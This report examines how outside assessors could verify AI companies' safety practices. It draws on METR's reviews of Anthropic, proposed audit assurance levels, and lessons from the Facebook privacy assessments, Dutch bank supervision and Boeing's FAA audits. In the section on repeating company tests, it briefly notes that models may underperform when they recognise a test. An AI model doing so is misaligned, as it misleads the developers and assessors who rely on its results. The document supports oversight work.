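Anthropic could veto the publication of this review, but METR could tell the public that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic had the same veto over a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic made no redactions to either review.

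In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more evidence than before and again found the risk low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

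### Checking a company against its own framework

METR mostly examined whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were sound. Another kind of review would check whether a company does what it promised in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that companies commission outsiders to do this. When the paper appeared, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

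The paper distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework would control the risks. If a framework commits an organisation only to "appropriate" testing before release, a compliance reviewer can rarely find a breach.

A company that commissions a compliance review has to settle six questions: who conducts it, which information sources the reviewer may use, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what to tell outsiders, how the findings affect development and release, and when the reviews take place. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* offers a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach to each question, so a company could be thorough on some and do the minimum on others.

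A document review becomes a direct assessment if the reviewers also use interviews and system logs. Deciding what consequences the review will have matters nearly as much as choosing its sources, since a company can ignore a critical review that reaches only its managers and doesn't affect the next release.

According to the paper, such reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure outsiders. It also lists drawbacks, including expense, damage to reputation and the security risk of giving outsiders sensitive information, and suggests borrowing precautions from other industries. A lighter review costs less and carries less security risk, but gives less assurance.

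### What reading is good for

Document review takes less effort than putting people inside a company. Three people wrote METR's October review, and METR's review of the February Risk Report took about seven weeks from the first documents to the final draft. The Future of Life Institute could cover nine companies on three continents, including several that would probably have refused to let an inspector in.

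A reviewer can also ask every company the same questions and repeat them later. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition. Since that edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. This was the first time xAI had not returned the survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing answers rather than worse practice.

Reading documents is a particularly good way to find commitments that are missing or vague. The institute's panel urged four of the nine companies to publish a full safety framework. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, and it noted that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. From those two findings, an assessor would learn a good deal about whether safety reviewers can say no, without visiting either company.

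Written commitments also let outsiders see when a company backs away from them. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger points. Critics could show this because they had the earlier versions. In some cases a regulator can also penalise a company for a false statement, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with Facebook.

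### The Facebook assessments

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, issued an order against Facebook in July 2012 over its handling of users' privacy. The order, as quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FOIA Cases*, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much user information it made accessible to third parties and what steps it took to verify those parties' privacy protections. Facebook also had to maintain a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments, the first of which was due in April 2013, with others in 2015 and 2017.

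Records that EPIC (2018) obtained from the FTC show that Facebook presented its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Facebook made documentation of the controls available to PwC. A company that writes the assertions also largely determines what the assessor looks for, so an assessor can confirm all 61 controls and still miss a risk that none of them addresses.

PwC's reports up to 2017 were clean. Between 2014 and 2016, years covered by the 2015 and 2017 assessments, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly collected the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. PwC was assessing compliance with the FTC order, not with privacy law in general, but that hardly explains why it missed the problem, because third parties' access to data was one of the order's main subjects.

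The Facebook case shows that a structured, repeated assessment by a large firm can produce clean results while a serious failure is going on. It is harder to establish what PwC did wrong. The Daily Herald reported that heavy redactions in the 54-page public version of the 2017 assessment obscured what the firm had studied. It was not clear whether the assessors had seen Facebook's source code or algorithms. PwC may have tested some controls itself, so the case doesn't prove that it only read documents.

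By contrast, PwC's next assessment, for 2017 to 2019, found that Facebook had mismanaged employees' privacy training and had not properly vetted new products and features, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook's practice may have got worse, but it seems at least as likely that PwC looked harder, because the scandal had broken by then and the FTC had announced an investigation.

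In July 2019 the US government filed a complaint alleging that Facebook had breached the 2012 order in three ways. According to the FTC, the complaint alleged that Facebook misled users about their control over their data, misrepresented what data third parties could get, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The first two allegations concerned Facebook's own statements, while the third directly contradicted the clean assessments. Facebook settled for $5 billion and accepted a new order.

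The new order changed what an assessor may rely on. The assessor has to gather facts independently, take samples and run tests, and must not rely "primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management", as the FTC (2019) put it when announcing the settlement. Under that wording, the assessor can still use what managers say as supporting evidence, but has to judge how much is too much. JD Supra, a legal news site, described the rule more strictly, as a ban on basing conclusions on management's assertions at all.

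Other provisions reduce management's influence over the assessor. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove them. A new board privacy committee, with no managers on it, must discuss privacy risks with the assessor both with and without management present.

The order still requires signed statements, however. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and designated compliance officers must certify every quarter that the company is following its privacy programme. The FTC (2019) noted that anyone who certifies falsely can face civil and criminal penalties. This gives the signers a strong reason to find out what their staff are doing before they sign.

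## How assessors examine practice directly

The 2019 order requires Facebook's assessor to gather its own evidence. Assessors who want to do the same at an AI company can borrow most of their techniques from financial auditing and bank supervision.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as system documentation, shows how it plans to carry that out. Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and technical information comes from logs, test results and the models themselves.

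Gomez and colleagues argue that only operational information can reveal a gap between written process and real behaviour. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of operations found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. The claim seems slightly too strong for AI companies, because an assessor who hasn't yet interviewed anyone can see from a deployment log that a release went out without a sign-off. The log doesn't show why that happened, though.

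### Tracing one release

An assessor can start by reconstructing a single release. At the company with the sign-off rule, the assessor would establish when the tests ended, when the reviewer received the results, when executives set the launch date, when the reviewer signed and when the deployment system made the model available. Ideally, each time would come from both a system record and someone who was there.

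An assessor can often learn more from the order of events than from any single document. If executives announced the launch before the tests began, and the reviewer had only one afternoon with the results, refusing approval was probably never a realistic option, even if the review form was fully completed.

Gomez and colleagues list several checks that would fit into such a reconstruction. An auditor can look for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern in the minutes, or compare cryptographic fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone alters a file) to confirm that the company deployed the model it tested.

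The main weakness of tracing a single release is that it may not be typical. A company that chooses the release will choose a flattering one, so the assessor should choose it. Staff probably take the most care over the biggest launches, so it makes sense to trace a minor release as well, such as a version for internal use. Memories also fade, and people who know how a launch turned out tend to remember having expected that outcome.

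### Interviews and surveys

To learn whether the reviewer could have refused, an assessor needs to ask people at several levels, because their accounts may differ. The head of safety may sincerely believe that anyone can stop a launch, while the engineer who ran the tests may remember a manager asking for a shorter summary. The assessor can compare these accounts by interviewing people separately about the same release. Questions about particular events, such as "When did a reviewer last say no?", are harder to answer with general assurances.

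Interviewing staff across ranks takes a lot of time. When Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, audited its own culture, auditors interviewed about 200 staff, or 15% of the total, from the board to the branches. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and was confidential, according to *Directors Corporate Culture and the Role of Boards Leeds Building Society*, a case study from Britain's Financial Reporting Council. The auditors scored answers from one to six so they could analyse the results numerically.

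Financial auditors have learned not to rely on interviews alone. Protiviti (2023), a consultancy, summarises US inspectors' findings on audits and lists "no substantive procedures beyond inquiry" among the deficiencies in auditors' work on accounting estimates, meaning that the auditors had asked questions but not checked the answers.

A survey can reach far more people than interviews can, and staff may be more honest if it is anonymous. It can also show differences between teams. If 90% of the policy staff but only 40% of the engineers believe that a safety objection would delay a launch, the assessor knows whom to interview next. But survey answers depend heavily on the wording, as the dispute over Anthropic's survey of 16 employees showed. Anonymity also protects people less in a small team. If a company has three safety reviewers, managers can easily guess who complained.

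### Sampling decisions against system logs

Tracing and interviews take too long for an assessor to cover hundreds of releases, so the assessor draws a sample of releases and compares each sign-off form with the deployment logs. The chance of finding a breach depends on how common breaches are, how many decisions the assessor checks, and how reliably each check detects a breach.

Suppose a share p of the decisions broke the rule and the assessor picks n decisions at random. Let s be the probability that the assessor recognises a breach when looking at one. Each check then finds a breach with probability ps. The chance that all n checks find nothing is about (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is about 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

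The table gives the results when one decision in ten broke the rule. The values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real assessors.

| Chance of recognising a breach (s) | Chance of finding at least one in 10 decisions | Decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 149 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row describes an assessor who reads only the forms at a company where staff falsify them competently. The false forms look exactly like true ones, so reading a thousand forms is no better than reading ten, and only evidence from outside the forms would help.

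Better checks can also help more than a bigger sample when s is low but above zero. With s at 0.2, doubling the sample from 10 to 20 decisions raises the chance of finding a breach from 18% to 33%. If the sample stays at 10 but s rises to 0.8, the chance is 57%.

The formula holds only if the assessor draws at random from a complete list of releases, because a release that nobody recorded can't turn up in a sample of records. The checks must also succeed or fail independently. If one person falsified every form in the same way, an assessor fooled once will probably be fooled every time, and the true chance of detection is lower than the formula gives.

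Random sampling is also better at finding frequent lapses than rare ones. If one decision in a hundred broke the rule, even a perfect check of ten random decisions would find a breach only about 10% of the time. Assessors can therefore add releases that look risky to the sample, such as those deployed on the day of a deadline. This should turn up more breaches, but assessors can't use the hand-picked cases to estimate how common breaches are.

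### Repeating the company's own tests

The form in the release example has a summary of safety tests attached. An assessor can rerun some of those tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors who do this can detect companies that report only their favourable results. If the model is much better at writing attack code than the summary suggested, the assessor can ask who chose the results that went to the reviewer.

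An assessor who repeats a company's test may get a different result even if the company reported its own honestly, because models give varying answers to the same question and small changes to the surrounding software can move a score. If the results match, the test itself may still be bad. Some models may also perform below their real ability when they recognise a test, which would mislead both the company and the assessor.

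Brundage and colleagues want assessors to run their own additional tests in secure environments that hide the tests from the company and the company's secrets from the assessor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, built by the nonprofit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems not in public use.

### Live decisions, drills and unannounced visits

An assessor who attends a release meeting can see things that the minutes usually leave out. The minutes may record that the committee "discussed the safety findings", but the assessor would notice that the discussion took two minutes, or that the reviewer started to object and the head of product changed the subject. However, people may behave differently because they know the assessor is there.

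Incident drills test a part of governance that a company may rarely use. An assessor might tell the on-call engineer on a Friday evening that the newest model appears to be helping someone break into a hospital's network. The assessor records how long the engineer takes to reach someone authorised to take the model offline, and whether that person knows how to do it.

Many companies run cheaper "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. Staff can say they would pull the logs without checking that the logs exist. Gomez and colleagues give an invented but plausible example of an audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had removed key conversation data before investigators could use it. A drill in which staff have to fetch the data would expose that problem. Even a realistic drill mostly tests ability, though. An executive who readily takes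 a model offline in a drill, when little is at stake, might hesitate when real customers would lose service.

An unannounced visit gives the company no time to prepare. The assessor could ask in the morning for the sign-off form and test results for a model that went live the previous night. If the form appears two days later, it may have been filled in after the fact, and other forms may have been too. At an AI company, however, most of the evidence is in software, and an assessor without access to it may learn little from a visit. A surprise visit therefore works best when the assessor has already arranged access to the logs.

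### How the Dutch central bank examines behaviour

The most developed way of combining these techniques comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, decided that it had looked too much at figures and too little at the people behind them. It began to assess behaviour and culture in 2010, and central bank staff writing for VoxEU called it the first supervisor in the world to target them as risk factors. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, its 2015 book for fellow supervisors, explains the method.

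The supervisors start by reading about the institution's structure, incentives and known problems. They choose one strategic decision to study, such as a merger or a new product, and meet the management board in person to explain the inspection. They collect minutes and other papers about the decision and ask every board member to fill in a self-assessment. Some members have instead referred the supervisors to their CVs or replied that they didn't understand the questions, but the supervisors generally insist that they complete the self-assessment.

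Interviews are the core of the method. The supervisors compare each person's formal role in the decision with what that person did, and they listen for odd uses of language. On one board, members kept using the word "respect", so the supervisors asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the members still didn't know each other well and that their politeness was hindering plain criticism.

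The supervisors also survey employees, and late in the inspection two of them usually sit in on a board meeting. They note who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and whose comments change the outcome, but pay little attention to the subject under discussion. De Nederlandsche Bank accepts that one meeting is not enough for major conclusions and uses it mainly to check its findings from other evidence.

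Each interviewer first sorts the findings alone, and then the team compares notes. The team accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. Colleagues who were not involved in the inspection, including some from the other Dutch financial supervisor, question the findings before and after the team settles on a rating. A red rating means the institution has to change soon, orange means it has somewhat longer, and green means the supervisors see no need to intervene for now.

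By 2015 the supervisors had completed more than 50 assessments, and more than half of the boards they assessed had serious cultural problems. A typical problem was a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. Some board members lost their jobs. The supervisors choose institutions partly because something already looks wrong, so these figures don't describe Dutch finance as a whole.

It is less clear whether the assessments made banks safer. De Nederlandsche Bank cites a favourable review by an independent consultancy, but the review seems to have mainly recorded the opinions of board members, experts and other interested parties. Conley, Williams and colleagues interviewed 25 supervisors, bankers and advisers for *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (2019). They found that the response was generally positive but that the tangible effect was unproven.

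An assessor could use much of this method at an AI company by treating a model release as the strategic decision, but would need to look further below senior management. The FRC's *De Nederlandsche Bank* notes that the Dutch supervisors concentrate on boards and senior managers and spend less time on how culture develops lower down. Some of the bankers Conley and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint, and one called middle managers the most important agents of change in a bank. At an AI company, the safety reviewer and the test engineers may work several levels below the board, so an assessor who didn't look that far down could miss the pressure on them.

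### Do people behave normally when somebody is watching?

The Dutch bankers gave Conley and colleagues very different accounts of whether boards behave differently when observed. One recalled that board members agreed to be on their best behaviour but had forgotten the observers after five minutes. Another said the supervisors themselves believed that a truly domineering chief executive could keep up an act for only half an hour. But a third, a chief executive, had told colleagues during an observed meeting that they were "acting weird". That board settled its disagreements beforehand so that the supervisors would not misread them. An adviser said that clients postponed sensitive topics until the supervisors had gone.

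The last two accounts are the most worrying. It may well be true that nobody can put on an act for three hours, but a board doesn't need to if it moves its argument to a day when the assessor isn't there.

Conley and colleagues suggest observing more meetings and checking the results against interviews with more junior staff. An assessor could also compare the observed meeting's agenda with those before and after it, to see whether difficult items were moved to another meeting. Starting with past decisions is probably the best protection, because people can shade their account of a past release but can't change how they behaved during it. Long stays may also help, which is one argument for embedded assessors, who work inside a company for months.

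An assessor's presence can change behaviour for the better. If a reviewer speaks up because an assessor is in the room, that release may be safer, but the assessor will learn less about how releases are usually reviewed.

Despite these problems, other supervisors observe organisations directly. Allen & Overy, a law firm, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) occasionally attends board and committee meetings at the banks it supervises, partly to see whether the chair or chief executive dominates.

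### Are judgments of culture too subjective?

One assessor might see trust in a quiet meeting where another sees fear. De Nederlandsche Bank admits that some subjectivity is inevitable. It first argues that perceptions are proper evidence because people act on them. Engineers who believe that refusing a launch would end their careers won't refuse, even if the belief is false.

That is a good answer about the employees' perceptions, but it doesn't deal with the assessor's own. The central bank relies on several methods to check those, and on the sessions in which colleagues challenge the findings. These precautions should catch one person's bias more reliably than a bias the whole profession shares.

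Some bankers wanted a more objective method. One told Conley and colleagues that regular surveys could track culture and predict problems. The central bank had used a numerical measure in an early pilot but dropped it, and its staff prefer to judge each institution against broad principles. Their worry about numbers is reasonable, since a bank that knows the measure can try to raise its score without improving its culture. But broad principles give the supervisor a lot of discretion. No Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive, for example, and one bank's lawyer objected that supervisors were in effect making law without democratic control.

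Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the central bank, avoids part of this argument by talking less about culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he says the subject is ultimately behaviour, which governance affects. The ECB has also become more cautious about setting expectations in this area. Elderson (2026) wrote in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* that the ECB was thoroughly reviewing its guide on governance and risk culture, as part of a wider effort to simplify its publications. The ECB (2026) plans to replace the draft guide in early 2027 with a report that only describes good practices.

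An assessor checking the sign-off rule can mostly follow Maijoor's advice. A claim that the reviewer received the test results less than a day before launch in four of fifteen releases is much easier to settle than a claim that the company has "a weak safety culture", which the company can dispute indefinitely.

### Four levels of assurance

An assessor's choice of techniques depends on how much access, time and money they have. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

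| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements, a few key staff | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring conflicts between policies and other documents | Gaps between documents and practice; secret systems; deliberate concealment |
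| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
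| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

Gaps between policy and practice first become visible at AAL-2, and only in the areas auditors examine. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. A sample conclusion at that level is that auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to what the assessor of the sign-off rule wants to know. At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, including exceptions to safety rules.

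Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

The levels are a proposal, and experience may show that their boundaries should be drawn differently. They also group methods that take little work with methods that take much more. For example, comparing fifteen sign-off forms with a deployment log might take a day, and a company could allow it in an otherwise limited review.

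Higher levels also give more protection against abstraction errors. Brundage and colleagues name four, and each calls for a different check:

- Portfolio blindness (missing a riskier model): records of how the company uses its computing power can help auditors find models that it did not mention.
- Configuration drift (changes after the test): auditors need to compare the product in use with the version they examined, and to do so more than once.
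- Non-compositional safety (safe parts, unsafe whole): auditors have to test the assembled product.
- Boundary mismatch (a guarded product but exposed weights): auditors have to look at where the company stores the weights, as well as at the product.

An AAL-1 audit rules out only some of these errors. AAL-2 auditors confirm that they have examined the systems in actual use, which partly addresses the drift problem. At AAL-3, the remaining errors are few and well defined.

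### When an outsider can rely on internal audit

Many large companies employ their own auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, so they could use nearly every technique described here. Gomez and colleagues want frontier AI companies to set up such teams. They point out that internal audit could help companies meet the EU Code's requirement to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risk adequately.

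Internal auditors could examine the models, the technical systems around them, or governance. Governance audits cost least and stay valid longest, because reporting lines change more slowly than models. But Gomez and colleagues warn that these audits can fail to reflect how the technical systems actually work. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but still left known security flaws unpatched. Technical audits take considerable work. The sample audit plan from Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 days to check how the audited company tests for dangerous hacking ability, and 80 days for incident response.

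A company can hire internal auditors as staff, pay an outside firm to do the work, or combine the two. Employees know how the company works and can examine confidential material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about daily practice and needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the staff who can bring in specialists. A company can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

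Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself, but an outside assessor can still use the work under certain conditions. According to the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, the US auditing standard AS 2605 requires external auditors to assess internal auditors' competence and objectivity before relying on their work. In a letter to the US audit regulator, the IIA argues that the standard's criteria are out of date, noting that the international equivalent was revised in 2013. The IIA has an interest in its members being trusted more. Even under newer criteria, external auditors would still need to check internal auditors' competence and objectivity.

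At an AI company, the assessor would check whether the internal auditors understand the safety tests, whether any of them helped to design the controls they now audit, and who can dismiss the chief auditor. It would be a good sign if the auditors had reported something that senior managers disliked and the company had acted on it.

If the answers are satisfactory, the assessor can repeat part of the internal auditors' work and use the rest. Suppose the auditors compared all fifteen releases with the deployment logs and found three without forms. The assessor might choose five of those comparisons to redo, and accept the other ten if the results match. The assessor should still interview the safety reviewer in person, because the reviewer may not want to tell a fellow employee that refusing a launch felt impossible.

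## Evidence from other industries on inspection and paperwork

Assessors have examined few AI companies directly, so most of the evidence on whether inspection works comes from older industries. Aviation offers one detailed case, and studies in workplace safety, pollution control and hospitals have used comparison groups. These studies compare more inspection with less, or weeks when inspectors are present with weeks when they are not, but none compares inspection with document review.

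### The audits before the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some versions of the plane use as an exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Investigators never found the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

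Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody made a proper one. As a result, no quality inspector checked the plug after workers closed it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. An auditor who read every removal record at the plant would have seen nothing wrong with this plug. As with the missing sign-off forms in the release example, the auditor would have needed separate evidence of the work done.

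The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees US aircraft makers. Michael Whitaker, then its head, told senators in June 2024 that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off, too focused on paperwork audits, and not focused enough on inspections", FlightGlobal reported. He said the FAA should have had a much better view of what was happening at Boeing before the accident.

FAA inspectors did visit the factory floor, so that account is a little too simple. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, reports more than 300 FAA audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, when the FAA's own rules required only 54.

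The audits were poorly targeted, however. Final assembly of the 737 and the 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors chose which to audit based on their own experience and whatever was happening that day. They rarely came unannounced. They also rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times, such as pressurising the aircraft. Boeing kept data on which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most faulty work, but the inspectors did not ask for it.

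The FAA usually gave Boeing one to two weeks' notice of a routine audit, although no rule required it to. The agency said that auditors needed the right people and materials to be available, according to *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The FAA also kept poor records of its own work. Its audit database listed a process only if an inspector had found a breach there, so managers couldn't tell which processes inspectors had not checked. Over three years, inspectors recorded 107 breaches related to inspection and testing at the 737 plant, but classified only three as systemic. They classified one breach as isolated even though it involved faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of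 an isolated breach.

More careful document review would have helped too. Boeing requires a "first article inspection", a check of parts from the first production run, to show that a factory can make them to the approved design. DOT OIG found that only one of the seven fuselage sections of the 787 had a complete inspection on record, and that neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised this. That section was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors, though seven sections are too few to prove much. An auditor could have noticed that records were missing by reviewing the documents alone.

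Direct inspection also had gaps. From November 2019, only FAA employees could issue the certificates that declare new 737 MAX planes airworthy, so an FAA employee must have certified the Alaska Airlines plane. The place where the bolts should have been was probably out of sight by then.

### Six weeks on the factory floor

Three days after the accident, the FAA began a special audit of 737 MAX production at Renton and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. About 35 FAA staff took part over six weeks, and Boeing had roughly 48 hours' notice. The FAA alleged 97 breaches by Boeing and 21 by Spirit in a 116-page letter of findings, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed seven of 13, according to New York Times figures cited in Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit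 finds* (2024).

Some of the findings could hardly have come from documents. One inspector watched a mechanic measure a gap between two components with a one-inch piece of ruler from the mechanic's wallet. The mechanic had used it for at least three years, was teaching a trainee to do the same, and said the other door mechanics did so too. A quality inspector had seen this. The mechanic told the FAA that staff had reported the lack of a proper tool, without result.

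The layout of the floor prevented another mechanic from taking a required measurement, but the mechanic marked the step as complete because somebody would check it later. Someone reviewing the production records would have seen a completed step. The mechanic doesn't seem to have meant to deceive anyone.

The FAA also found problems by reading documents, including a written procedure that wrongly let staff delete quality records. Some of the clearest evidence of pressure on staff came from a survey summary that Boeing attached to the safety plan it sent the FAA. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing employees in May 2024, and only 47% responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards.

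The special audit doesn't show how much of the improvement in detection came from watching people work, because it also had more staff and gave less notice than routine audits, and its inspectors knew that something had gone badly wrong. The published findings are allegations, which Boeing could contest.

### Boeing since the accident

The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month and changed how it oversees manufacturers. *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (Whitaker, 2024) calls the new approach "audit plus inspection". The agency put more inspectors in the factories, though it did not station them there permanently, as is done at US nuclear plants. These inspectors check more often at critical points in production and talk more to employees. Boeing must also report performance measures, with limits that trigger corrective action.

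In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with its parts removal process. CBS News reported that the FAA replied it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight since the accident.

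The FAA has since returned some of the checking to Boeing. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it delivers planes from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

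An earlier attempt to return this authority gives some reason for caution, because the FAA drew the wrong conclusion from good first-hand evidence. FAA officials proposed the return in August 2023, and the official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. But DOT OIG analysed the FAA's own 737 inspection results and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month since December 2020, or nearly three in total.

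The managers behind the proposal also didn't know about open investigations into pressure on the Boeing employees who inspect planes on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reported 34 allegations, and the FAA had closed only 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The FAA agreed in 2024 to set measurable criteria for returning the authority. Outsiders would need to see how Boeing performed against those criteria to judge the July 2026 decision.

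### Random inspections in California

The Boeing case can't show how much inspections achieve, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Regulators also tend to inspect places that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make inspections look more effective than they are.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006 by choosing some of its inspection targets at random from workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that the agency did not select. They matched each pair by industry and region and, when there was more than one possible match, by number of employees.

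The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs from injury claims. There was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years. The researchers found no significant effect on employment, payroll or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the comparison group. The estimate for sales was close to zero but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

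The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that employers keep for the safety regulator. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, so injuries can appear to rise after a visit. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, gave an example from the late 1980s, when the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

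The study covered one regulator and single-site firms. It could not measure whether the threat of inspection makes other firms more careful, so it may understate the value of inspections.

The same researchers later ran a much larger study of 13,251 dangerous workplaces that the federal regulator, OSHA, had entered in a lottery between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work, or 4% fewer at the workplaces that inspectors visited. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that were not selected were still inspected within three years, which would make the measured effect smaller.

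Together, the two studies suggest that inspecting a dangerous workplace makes it somewhat safer. The federal study gives a better estimate of the size of the effect because its sample was much larger and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

### Why extra inspections in Gujarat did little

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more disappointing result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which can close a plant or cut off its utilities. (A separate experiment there, published in 2013, tested changes to how private auditors get paid.)

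The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants, according to a project summary by the research network J-PAL. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to receive extra inspections and left 479 under the usual regime. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

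In a study by Duflo and colleagues, one group of plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others, but its compliance improved only slightly. The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because random inspections found few of the extreme polluters.

When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used a mathematical model of the regulator's choices to estimate the effect of this targeting. They estimated that targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this figure comes from a simulation and is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and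 that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

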